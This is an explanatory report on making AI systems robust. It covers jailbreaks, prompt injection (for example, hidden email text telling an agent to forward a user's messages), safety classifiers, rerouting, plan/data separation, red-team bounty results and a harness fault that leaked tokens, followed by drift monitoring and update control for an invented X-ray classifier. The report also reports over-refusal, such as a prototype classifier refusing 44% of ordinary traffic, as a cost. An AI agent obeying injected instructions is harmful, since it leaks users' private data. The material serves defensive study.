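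In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that a model gives help its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is a victim of an attacker who hides an instruction in material the user's agent processes. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a test report by the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward the user's messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. The danger is greatest for agents that can both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

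No single measure stops all such attacks, so providers combine several.

### Training a model to refuse and to rank instructions

Developers train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and on similar but harmless requests paired with helpful answers. They also train it to rank instructions by source, typically with the developer's rules first, then the instructions of the company that built the product, then the user's request. The model should treat text in a letter or on a web page only as information.

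Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, on 61 malicious coding requests and 61 permitted ones. It ran each request ten times without extra safeguards. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and completed 98.4% of the permitted ones. Claude Opus 5 refused fewer malicious requests (83.6%) but completed more of the permitted ones (99.7%).

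In one test, training a model to refuse harmful requests did little against people trying to get around that training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, took a random tenth of the prompts that hired attackers had written and ran them on several versions of a model. A version with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16%, and a version trained to refuse gave them to about 14%. Both figures are low, probably because the attackers had reworded many questions until they no longer asked for anything harmful. Adding a classifier that checked the prompts cut the rate to 2%, and adding another that checked the answers cut it to 0.5%.

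### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

To build these classifiers, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids content about purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generated example conversations from the rules, and other software translated and paraphrased them to add variety. The researchers trained one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to score the answer after every token (a word or part of a word). If the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer.

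The paper reports on two systems whose results are easy to confuse. Anthropic tested the prototype against human attackers. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. No submitted method got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable as a product.

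A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5% on automatically generated attacks about chemical weapons. It also raised refusals on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A company could accept both increases, but the human attackers never tested this version.

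One attack on the prototype appeared to succeed because of a fault in the surrounding software, which released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. An answer can look harmless in isolation and still be harmful as a reply to a particular question, so the new system scores the two together. It also works in stages to save computation. A linear probe takes the activations a, numbers that the main model computes anyway, and calculates

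p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b),

where training sets w and b, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. In the paper's worked example, this takes roughly 20,000 times fewer operations than running a small separate language model. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the raw scores of both, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Combining them helps because the probe's errors overlap less with the classifier's than the errors of two separate classifiers do with each other.

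Human attackers tested four designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of traffic refused | Computation, relative to the 2025 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer (2025 design) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
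| One classifier for both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in computation is large, though the 3.5% figure is relative to the old classifiers' computation, not the main model's. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards over time. Expert attackers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

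The refusal rates also need careful interpretation. Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but their own copy of the older design refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% counts every refusal in general traffic, right or wrong. Specialists may be wrongly refused more often, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and the 2025 classifiers wrongly refused chemistry questions more often than other questions. A hospital's questions about overdoses and poisons could trigger either system, so the X-ray provider has to count wrongful refusals on its own users' requests.

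### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

A system can also respond to a flagged request without refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, requests that its classifiers flagged as risky went to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes flagged harmless requests. When that happens, the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

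Rerouting works well when the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities. On Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the classifiers for Fable 5.1 fired so consistently that it performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. Prompt injection depends less on ability, because even a weak model can follow an injected instruction to forward an email. In a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, 23% of the runs with Fable 5.1 were rerouted to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 1 of these 1,653 runs and in 4 of the 5,471 others. Anthropic concludes that rerouting did not reduce robustness on this benchmark. That may be right, but one success in 1,653 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, four times the rate observed in the other runs.

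Rerouting also puts two models in one product, so a test of one may partly measure the other. About half of the coding runs in that benchmark were rerouted to Opus 4.8. Users and assessors therefore need to know when a switch happens. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that one launch safeguard was invisible to users, and that Anthropic replaced it within 48 hours with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic revised the description in its system card two days after launch. A company that builds on a model with invisible safeguards cannot tell a poor answer from one that a safeguard has altered.

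### Limits on tools and permissions

Training and classifiers lower the chance that an attack succeeds, while restricted permissions limit the damage if it does. For example, a hospital assistant might have access only to the current patient's file, and the mail software might accept only addresses from the hospital's records. Ordinary code outside the model enforces both rules, so no wording in a letter can change them.

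*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can still leak sensitive data in a plausible message. A permission this broad allows the email regardless of where its content came from or whether it should go to that recipient.

Some products therefore check individual actions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, probes inspect what each tool returns before the model acts on it, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. The checks act at different points, but as with the voting models in the previous section, only counting the attacks that pass both can show how independent they are.

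### Separating trusted plans from untrusted data

CaMeL, a design from 2025, builds the separation between instructions and data that language models lack. Suppose a radiologist asks the invented assistant to summarise a letter and send the summary to the referring doctor:

1. A planning model receives the radiologist's request but never the letter. It writes a short program: fetch the letter, summarise it, look up the doctor's address in the hospital's records, send the summary.
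2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the summary, another language model reads the letter. This model has no tools and can only return text.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin. The summary comes from the letter and the address from the hospital's records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Here, text from a patient's letter may go only to an address from the hospital's records.

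The program has no step that sends the patient's file elsewhere, and an instruction in the letter cannot add one. If the interpreter and the policies are correct, the design guarantees limits on which actions can run and where data can flow, however persuasive the hidden text is. Because the design treats the language model as a black box, it should also cope better with new kinds of attack than a classifier, which may miss them.

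The guarantee does not cover whether the summary is accurate. A manipulated letter could still lead the reading model to describe an urgent case as routine, and the policy would allow that summary. If the program contains a condition such as "if the letter describes an emergency, move the patient up", the letter also influences an action by design.

CaMeL's guarantee can be weaker in practice than in theory. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some of Python's features, such as error handling and programs' ability to inspect themselves, make plans hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about how information flows. It recommends a special language with bounded loops and simple, explicit conditions.

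Separation also makes the agent less useful. A request such as "do what the letter asks" is hard to plan without reading the letter, and someone has to write and maintain the policies. A provider that uses this design should report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with and without the separation, along with the number of attacks the separation blocks.

### Confirmation and account-level monitoring

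Whether to move a patient in the queue depends on what the letter says, so the decision cannot be written into a fixed plan beforehand. The assistant can ask a radiologist to approve the move. The approval screen should show the exact action and the passage in the letter that prompted it. Ordinary software should generate the screen, because a manipulated model might describe the action misleadingly.

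People stop reading approval requests that are nearly always fine. If an assistant asks a department's staff for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the staff will see a malicious one every 50 days on average. The provider should reserve confirmation for actions that are hard to undo or could hurt someone. It can test whether confirmation works by inserting harmless but obviously wrong requests and counting how many the staff reject.

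Account-level monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, such as a user whose requests the classifiers keep blocking. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If there is a 20% chance that the provider closes the account after each failed attempt, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding drops to about 5%. That chance rises if the attacker can easily open new accounts.

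Monitoring can also detect what checks on single requests would miss. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking and never got a working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions, however, its testers produced a working exploit by combining answers that Anthropic's policy permits with the work of a less capable model. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well on their own.

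Monitoring the user's account helps less against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim. The X-ray provider would instead have to look for patterns by source, such as several suspicious letters from one sender.

### Attack-success rates in system cards

AI companies publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. The table gives recent rates for prompt injection. Gray Swan's benchmark uses attacks from public competitions in which people tried to hijack agents. The results cover 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

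| Model | Test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan | – | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, instructions hidden in content | 3.77% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, instructions from the user | 0.05% | – | – |

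The figures for Claude and Gemini come from Anthropic's card, where most other companies' models fall between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. The OpenAI figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. According to the article, they measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

Newer models on sale include Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's reporting has been less specific. VentureBeat found that the card for Gemini 3, an earlier model, gave improvements over previous models but no absolute attack rates.

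It would be a mistake to rank GPT-5.6 Sol against Claude from this table. OpenAI and Gray Swan used different attacks and scenarios, and the number of attempts changes the result a great deal. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A single attack attempt against Claude Fable 5 succeeds 0.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 8.6% of the time, but the measured figure is 6.5%. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts at a hard one add little. Providers should therefore measure the success rate over many attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

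The attacker's skill matters as much. Gray Swan's benchmark replays attacks that people wrote for other models in competitions. Models that were targets in those competitions tend to do worse, so Anthropic left them out of its comparison. OpenAI generated its direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained for this purpose. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and it also runs adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence.

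Gray Swan also tested the models with different safeguards. It tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, but with the general classifiers and the switch to an older model. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra protection. Averages also hide higher attack success rates in some settings. After 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.3% of coding cases and 4.1% of cases where the agent operated a computer through its screen.

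### Building on another company's model

The X-ray provider will probably send requests to another company's language model over the internet rather than train its own. A low rate of successful attacks in that company's system card does not show how well the X-ray assistant resists them, because the assistant has different tools, instructions and documents. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* that the finished application has to be tested even when the model comes from elsewhere. A general-purpose model has so many possible inputs and uses that its developer can hardly test them all.

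The provider also remains legally responsible. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that under the EU's AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model must ensure that the finished system complies. The company may lack the technical information to show compliance, although developers of general-purpose models have their own documentation duties.

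Upstream models also change quickly. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released the next version ten weeks later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, warns that the new model behaves differently from earlier ones in a few ways, and covers approvals, refusals and instructions written for older models. An instruction that reliably made the assistant ask before moving a patient could therefore work less well after an update.

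Requesting a fixed version of the model helps, but the other company may still be able to change the classifiers, thresholds and rerouting rules around it. The model can also become unavailable. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, customers lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, days after its launch, because of a US export-control directive. If the X-ray provider plans to switch to another model in such a case, it has to test that model too.

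The provider keeps most control over the safeguards in its own software, which are permissions, the separation of plans from data, and confirmation screens. An update to the language model cannot loosen a rule that the mail software enforces. A robustness claim based mainly on these safeguards is therefore more likely to remain valid after upstream changes than one based on the model's refusals. The provider should still log which model version answered each request, and repeat its attack tests when the version changes and at regular intervals in between.

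### What the provider must record

The file should describe each layer's role, who operates it, and what happens to a request that it stops. For every test, it should also contain:

- the configuration: model version, instructions, tools, permissions, thresholds, and which safeguards were on, including any switch to another model;
- the attackers: what they knew, how long they worked, whether they used automated tools, and whether they could adapt to the defence;
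- the number of successes after one attempt and after many, separately for each kind of harmful action;
- wrongful refusals and wrongly rerouted requests, measured on real requests from the product's own users;
- the date of any upstream system card that the provider relies on, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, changed six days after publication.

The invented provider might test its assistant on 200 attack scenarios and 2,000 harmless requests:

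| Configuration | Succeeded within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 12 (6%) | 58 (29%) | 121 (60.5%) | 4 (0.2%) |
| With classifiers | 3 (1.5%) | 17 (8.5%) | 52 (26%) | 31 (1.6%) |
| With classifiers, permission limits and confirmation | 0 | 1 (0.5%) | 4 (2%) | 31 (1.6%) |

With classifiers alone, the assistant looks safe after one attempt, but an attacker who keeps trying succeeds in a quarter of the scenarios. Permission limits and confirmation stop most of the remaining attacks without adding refusals. They may slow staff down, but this table does not measure that. As with referral rates, the provider should break refusals down by group, for example by separately counting refusals for letters about overdoses.

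## Monitoring for change and controlling updates

An assistant built on another company's language model can change when that company updates the model. The hypothetical X-ray classifier can become unreliable when conditions at the hospital change, even if its weights stay the same.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses "feature drift" for a change in P(X), how often each kind of input X occurs, and "concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each correct answer Y for a given input. New portable scanners that produce grainier images cause feature drift. If the hospital decides that small collapsed lungs now count as urgent, concept drift occurs because the same image has a different correct answer. The system's outputs can also alter the data it later receives, which can cause either kind of drift.

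A provider can observe the input, X, as soon as an image arrives. Detecting a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the input, requires correct answers, according to *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025). Those answers may take weeks to obtain.

### Deployed systems that got worse

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds, but all four got worse. The table shows two of them. A calibration slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme.

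| System | Measure | Before release | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk prediction from CT and MR scans | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration slope | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Sepsis risk | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| | Calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

In the first six months, the sepsis system's AUROC barely changed while its calibration worsened considerably, so a provider who tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing and delayed inputs than with changes in the patients. These correlations come from one organisation, but they are a good reason to monitor the data feed as well as the images.

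A threshold can also become outdated while the model ranks cases as well as ever. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google's mammography system at 12 London sites without letting it affect patients' care. The researchers had set its threshold using data from 2016. In 2023, the system recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the older data. After about two weeks, the researchers changed the threshold, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

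In the older data, the system's recall rate was 10.9% on a newer scanner model and 6.3% on the older one. This difference was a warning sign, but the newer scanner supplied only a small share of the images.

### A monitoring loop

For the X-ray classifier, a monitoring loop could run as follows:

1. **Reference data.** The provider stores the scanner types, image statistics and model outputs from the images used in the acceptance test.
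2. **Live window.** The software collects the same information for the latest 1,000 images at each hospital.
3. **Statistic.** It calculates how far the window differs from the reference.
4. **Alarm.** If the result crosses a level fixed in advance, the software notifies a named engineer.
5. **Diagnosis.** The engineer looks for a broken data feed, a software update, a new scanner or a change in patients, and asks radiologists to label a sample.
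6. **Action.** The provider repairs the feed, resets the threshold, suspends the system or retrains the model. If the change is harmless, the engineer records why.

The reference that monitoring software compares against should stay fixed between approved updates. If the software compares each month only with the month before, a slow change may never trigger an alarm.

### The population stability index

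One common statistic is the population stability index (PSI),

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e),

where e is a group's expected share, from the reference data, and a is its actual share in the live window. The table applies it to an invented hospital that starts using its emergency department's portable scanners more often.

| Source of image | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI | Urgent cases detected |
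|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scanners | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 96% |
| Portable scanners on wards | 30% | 30% | 0 | 93% |
| Portable scanners in emergency | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 76% |

The total PSI is about 0.063. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no important change, and Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, uses 0.2 as the standard industry alarm level. The total is below both, so neither would trigger an alarm. But if urgent cases follow the same shares, overall detection falls from 91.1% to 89.1%, below the provider's claimed 90%.

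Detection on the emergency scanners could also fall to 60%, for instance after a change in their image-processing software. Overall detection would then be 84.3%, but the PSI would still be 0.063, because it is calculated from image counts and doesn't measure whether the answers are right.

Small monitoring windows cause false alarms. With B groups, n live records and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average population stability index (PSI) of about (B − 1)/n. Ten groups and 50 records give 0.18, almost the industry alarm level. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with no real change. The PSI triggered an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on an average of 12.2 days with 150, and on 1.6 with 200.

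Monitoring more features produces more false alarms. If 14 independent tests run daily, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will give a false alarm on 51% of days. Engineers can set a stricter threshold for each test, but they will then miss more real changes.

### Whether alarms predict lost accuracy

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. A detector that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 after some delay, although the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. The alarm correctly indicated a change in the patients, but not a fall in this measure of performance. Detection also depended on window size. With 4,000 images, the detector picked up a 40% increase in the share of men, but with 500 it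 detected none of the increases the researchers tried.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested the link between alarms and harm more directly. A classifier's last layer computes its outputs from its internal features h as z = Wh + b. If a shift δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, so the features change but the outputs do not. The researchers made six such shifts in two chest X-ray models. A monitor on the features raised an alarm every time, and a monitor on the outputs never did.

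They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blur, noise and rotation. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. To measure harm, they used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true answer, coded as 0 or 1. The change in the model's average probabilities predicted the rise in this score with an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for assuming the average rise. The feature signals did no better than that assumption.

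This supports monitoring outputs, but only for some kinds of harm. For losses in AUROC, a feature signal was the best predictor, and the average-probability signal did worse than the simple assumption. The changes were also artificial, and both models were weak on these images, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. However, two better models gave similar results in the first experiment.

Monitors can also miss serious drops in performance. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gradually changed the relationship between two variables in generated data. Standard tests on each variable stayed below their alarm levels while the classifier's precision fell substantially. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but a lack of alarms is weak evidence that the model is still accurate.

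### Estimating accuracy before the answers arrive

Confidence-based performance estimation, which AESIA recommends when correct answers are unavailable, uses the model's own confidence to estimate its accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (1/M) Σ qᵢ,

where M is the number of images and qᵢ is the calibrated confidence in answer i. If 800 of 1,000 answers have 95% confidence and 200 have 70%, the estimate is 90%. If a new scanner makes the images harder and the split becomes 600 and 400, the estimate falls to 85%.

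The calculation assumes that answers given with 70% confidence are still correct 70% of the time. When the hospital changes its definition of "urgent", the images and confidences stay the same, so the estimate stays at 90% however many answers are now wrong. The assumption is risky because calibration often deteriorated first in Kopanitsa's results.

Calibrating each class separately can improve performance estimates, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) combined this calibration with several confidence scores. They report 43% less estimation error on real-world classification tasks than earlier methods. Their method still needs labelled images from the original setting. It focuses on changes in how images are acquired,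 so it suits a new scanner better than a new definition of disease.

A provider also needs to check some of the system's outputs against correct answers. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the images that a system has called normal. The sample has to be large. If 1 in 200 of the images called normal is urgent, a sample of 600 will contain three missed cases on average, but about 5% of such samples will contain none.

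### Feedback loops

An alert can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If early treatment prevents sepsis in half of those 40, only 20 develop it. The share of alerts that look correct falls from 40% to 20%, although the model is as good as before. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* analyses this effect, which might explain part of the decline in Kopanitsa's sepsis system. If the provider retrains on these records, the model learns that patients like the 20 who avoided sepsis through treatment are at low risk. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a simulation with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in which a model's influence on care made its predictions less valid over time.

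In the X-ray system, radiologists might examine flagged images more carefully than unflagged ones, and so overlook some of the urgent cases that the classifier missed. Those images would enter the next training set labelled "not urgent", and retraining would teach the classifier to repeat its errors.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce this risk as far as possible. AESIA advises applying the same measures to systems that providers retrain from time to time. The X-ray provider could record whether the radiologist had seen the flag before labelling an image, and have a random sample labelled without the flag. For the sepsis model, the records also need to show which patients received treatment because of an alert.

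### Testing and releasing an update

Retraining is not always the right response to an alarm. If images arrive with reversed brightness after a software update, the provider should repair the software rather than retrain the model on the reversed images. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause first and treats retraining as one option among several.

*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, calls for repeating every test run before the first release after any change to the model. These regression tests check whether an update has broken something that used to work. An average can hide such damage. Suppose the old version of an X-ray classifier detects 910 of 1,000 urgent test cases and the new version detects 930. The new version might have gained 45 cases and lost 25, and all 25 might come from one scanner. Engineers should therefore compare the versions case by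 case. They should also add recent images, because the old test set may not reflect the change that prompted the update.

The provider can then run the new version silently alongside the old one, as Kelly and colleagues did, or release it to a small share of users, which AESIA calls canary deployment. If a fault affects 1 in 500 images, a sample of 1,500 has a 95% chance of including at least one example, though someone still has to notice it. The pilot hospitals should also represent the operating range, because a fault that affects images from portable scanners won't appear at a hospital that has none.

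Rollback means returning to the previous version. The provider has to keep the old model together with its threshold, calibration and image-preparation software, because nobody has tested the old model with a new threshold. Staff also need a list of the images the faulty version processed, so that they can review them. Rollback does not help if the hospital has changed in a way that the old version cannot handle either.

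### Systems that keep learning

When a model trains only on new data, the updates can overwrite what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the X-ray provider retrains its model on portable images alone. The model's detection rate rises from 78% to 90% on those images but falls from 92% to 85% on fixed-scanner images. Backward transfer, one of the measures AESIA recommends reporting, is the average change in performance on earlier tasks, which here is −7 percentage points.

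One remedy, replay, mixes old images into the new training data. Another, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

L_new is the loss on the new data, θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. A larger λ protects old abilities better but makes it harder to learn new ones.

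Frequent updates can make a model worse. In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) studied models that learn from every new example and are reset whenever a drift detector raises an alarm. More false alarms were associated with higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, and with lower error in two. Resetting helped when the change was severe, but when it was mild, models that reset after a correct alarm did worse than models that kept learning. The data were artificial and a full reset is a drastic response, but the results are a reason not to let alarms trigger updates automatically.

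### Change plans agreed in advance

If every update needed a new approval, providers might leave known faults in place. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised it, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

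Similarly, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance do not count as substantial if they were part of the initial assessment and the technical documentation.

A plan that says only "the provider will improve the model" would give an assessor no specific change to approve. The invented provider's plan might set limits on changes as follows.

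| Change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Moving the decision threshold between 0.35 and 0.50 | Within the plan, if all tests pass |
| Retraining the same network on new images from declared scanners | Within the plan, if all tests pass |
| Adding a new scanner model | Reopens the assessment |
| Replacing the network with a different design | Reopens the assessment |
| Using the system for children | Reopens the assessment |

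Small permitted changes can add up. If the plan allows each update to reduce the detection rate by up to half a percentage point, six updates could reduce it by three points. The provider should compare every new version with both its immediate predecessor and the version the assessor originally examined.

### What the provider must record

Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, propose a short standard record of a model's version, data, operating range, test results and limitations. It covers the model and not the whole system, so a provider has to add the data feeds, where Kopanitsa found the strongest links to degradation. The file also needs the reference data, the formula for each statistic, the reasons for each alarm level, the change plan, and the test results and approval for every update. The invented provider might set these alarms:

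| Signal | Live window | Alarm level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or unreadable images | 1 hour | Above 2% | Within 1 hour: check the feed and warn radiologists |
| Share of images flagged urgent | 1,000 images | Below 8% or above 14% | Within 1 working day: label a sample |
| PSI for scanner shares | 1,000 images | 0.05 | Within 1 week: recalculate detection for the new mix |
| Detection in the radiologists' audit | 3 months | Below 90% for any scanner group | Same day: stop flagging for that group |

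The provider set the PSI level at 0.05 because a shift of 0.063 was enough to bring detection below 90%. With three groups and 1,000 images, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.002, so the stricter level should cause few false alarms. The log should give the cause of each alarm and the actual response time, including for alarms that turned out to be harmless. If engineers took three weeks to complete a check due within one, an assessor should rely on the actual time.

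## Testing whether a measure works

To find out whether one measure, such as training on noisy images, contributed anything, the provider has to run the system with and without it and compare the results. Monitoring shows only how the whole system behaves in use.

### A with-and-without comparison

AESIA divides a robustness assessment into six steps: setting objectives and metrics, planning experiments, running them, analysing the results, interpreting them and deciding. The provider of the invented X-ray classifier could test its noise training as follows:

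1. Write down the claim and the criterion. On noisy images from the declared scanners, the system must detect at least 90% of urgent cases, with a stated limit on false alarms.
2. Choose the changes and their severity. The noise runs from none, through the limit in the claim, to twice that limit. Some images also get low contrast, because the two problems can occur together.
3. Train one model with noisy copies of the images and one without. Keep the data, network and training time the same, and repeat both with several random seeds, since chance alone makes two training runs differ.
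4. Run both models on the same test images, inside the complete product.
5. Record the versions of the code, data and models, the seeds, the settings and the result for every image, including runs that failed.
6. Apply the criterion from step 1.

Windmann and colleagues recommend plotting performance against severity. The invented results show why.

| Noise in the image | Urgent cases detected without the measure | With the measure |
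|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 95% |
| Half the stated limit | 93% | 95% |
| Stated limit | 84% | 94% |
| Twice the limit | 52% | 71% |

Testing only at half the limit would have shown a gain of just two points. The first row shows a possible small drop in detection on clean images, and the last shows that detection falls steeply once the noise exceeds the claimed limit.

Because both models saw the same images, the engineers can compare them case by case. Of 300 urgent images at the stated limit, both models detected 240, only the noise-trained model detected 42, only the other detected 12, and both missed 6. With b = 42, c = 12 and n = 300, the gain and its approximate 95% interval are

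(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or 10 percentage points, give or take 4.7. The measure very probably helps at this noise level. Whether the system meets the 90% criterion is a separate question, because a measure can bring a real improvement and still leave the system below the threshold.

A comparison like this can also show that a safeguard is useless, as with the saliency heatmaps described earlier. Chapagai and colleagues stated three hypotheses about them in advance. They fitted an error detector on half of the patients in their original test set, with and without a score from the heatmaps, and compared the two versions on the other half and at two new sites. The confidence intervals ruled out any meaningful gain at every site, which is stronger evidence than not finding one. In Hanoi, the score made one model's error detector worse, lowering its AUROC by 0.023, because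 the kind of heatmaps associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital were associated with fewer errors in Hanoi.

### The police-report test

AESIA uses the example of a fictional classifier that helps Spanish police detect false reports. The risk is that a few keywords cause it to misclassify a report. The worst error is to classify a true report as false, because the police may then not handle it properly.

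The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports and takes a broad list of general Spanish words. It makes versions of each report by randomly replacing 5% of the words, then studies how much the classifier's output changes between the original and altered versions.

Suppose the provider alters 200 true and 200 false reports that the classifier had labelled correctly. If the classifier then labels 12 of the true reports "false" and 4 of the false ones "true", the label changes in 4% of all cases but in 6% of the true reports. The provider should set its limit on the rate for true reports, because labelling a true report "false" is the more harmful error. Using equal numbers of true and false reports makes this easier by supplying enough of both kinds.

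Random replacement can change a report's meaning, because some words matter more than others. Replacing 5% of a 200-word report changes ten words. If eight words are essential to the meaning, such as "not" or "knife", there is about a one-in-three chance that the software replaces at least one of them. A different label might then be right. Someone has to read a sample of the altered reports to see how often the meaning changes.

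The test is also a poor match for the risk it addresses, because words from a general list will seldom include the particular keywords that might mislead the classifier. AESIA has the provider list words associated with true and false reports for another check, and inserting those words would be a harder test. If the provider had trained the classifier on reports with swapped words, it would also need to test a version without that training to tell whether the training produced the result.

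### What each kind of test can show

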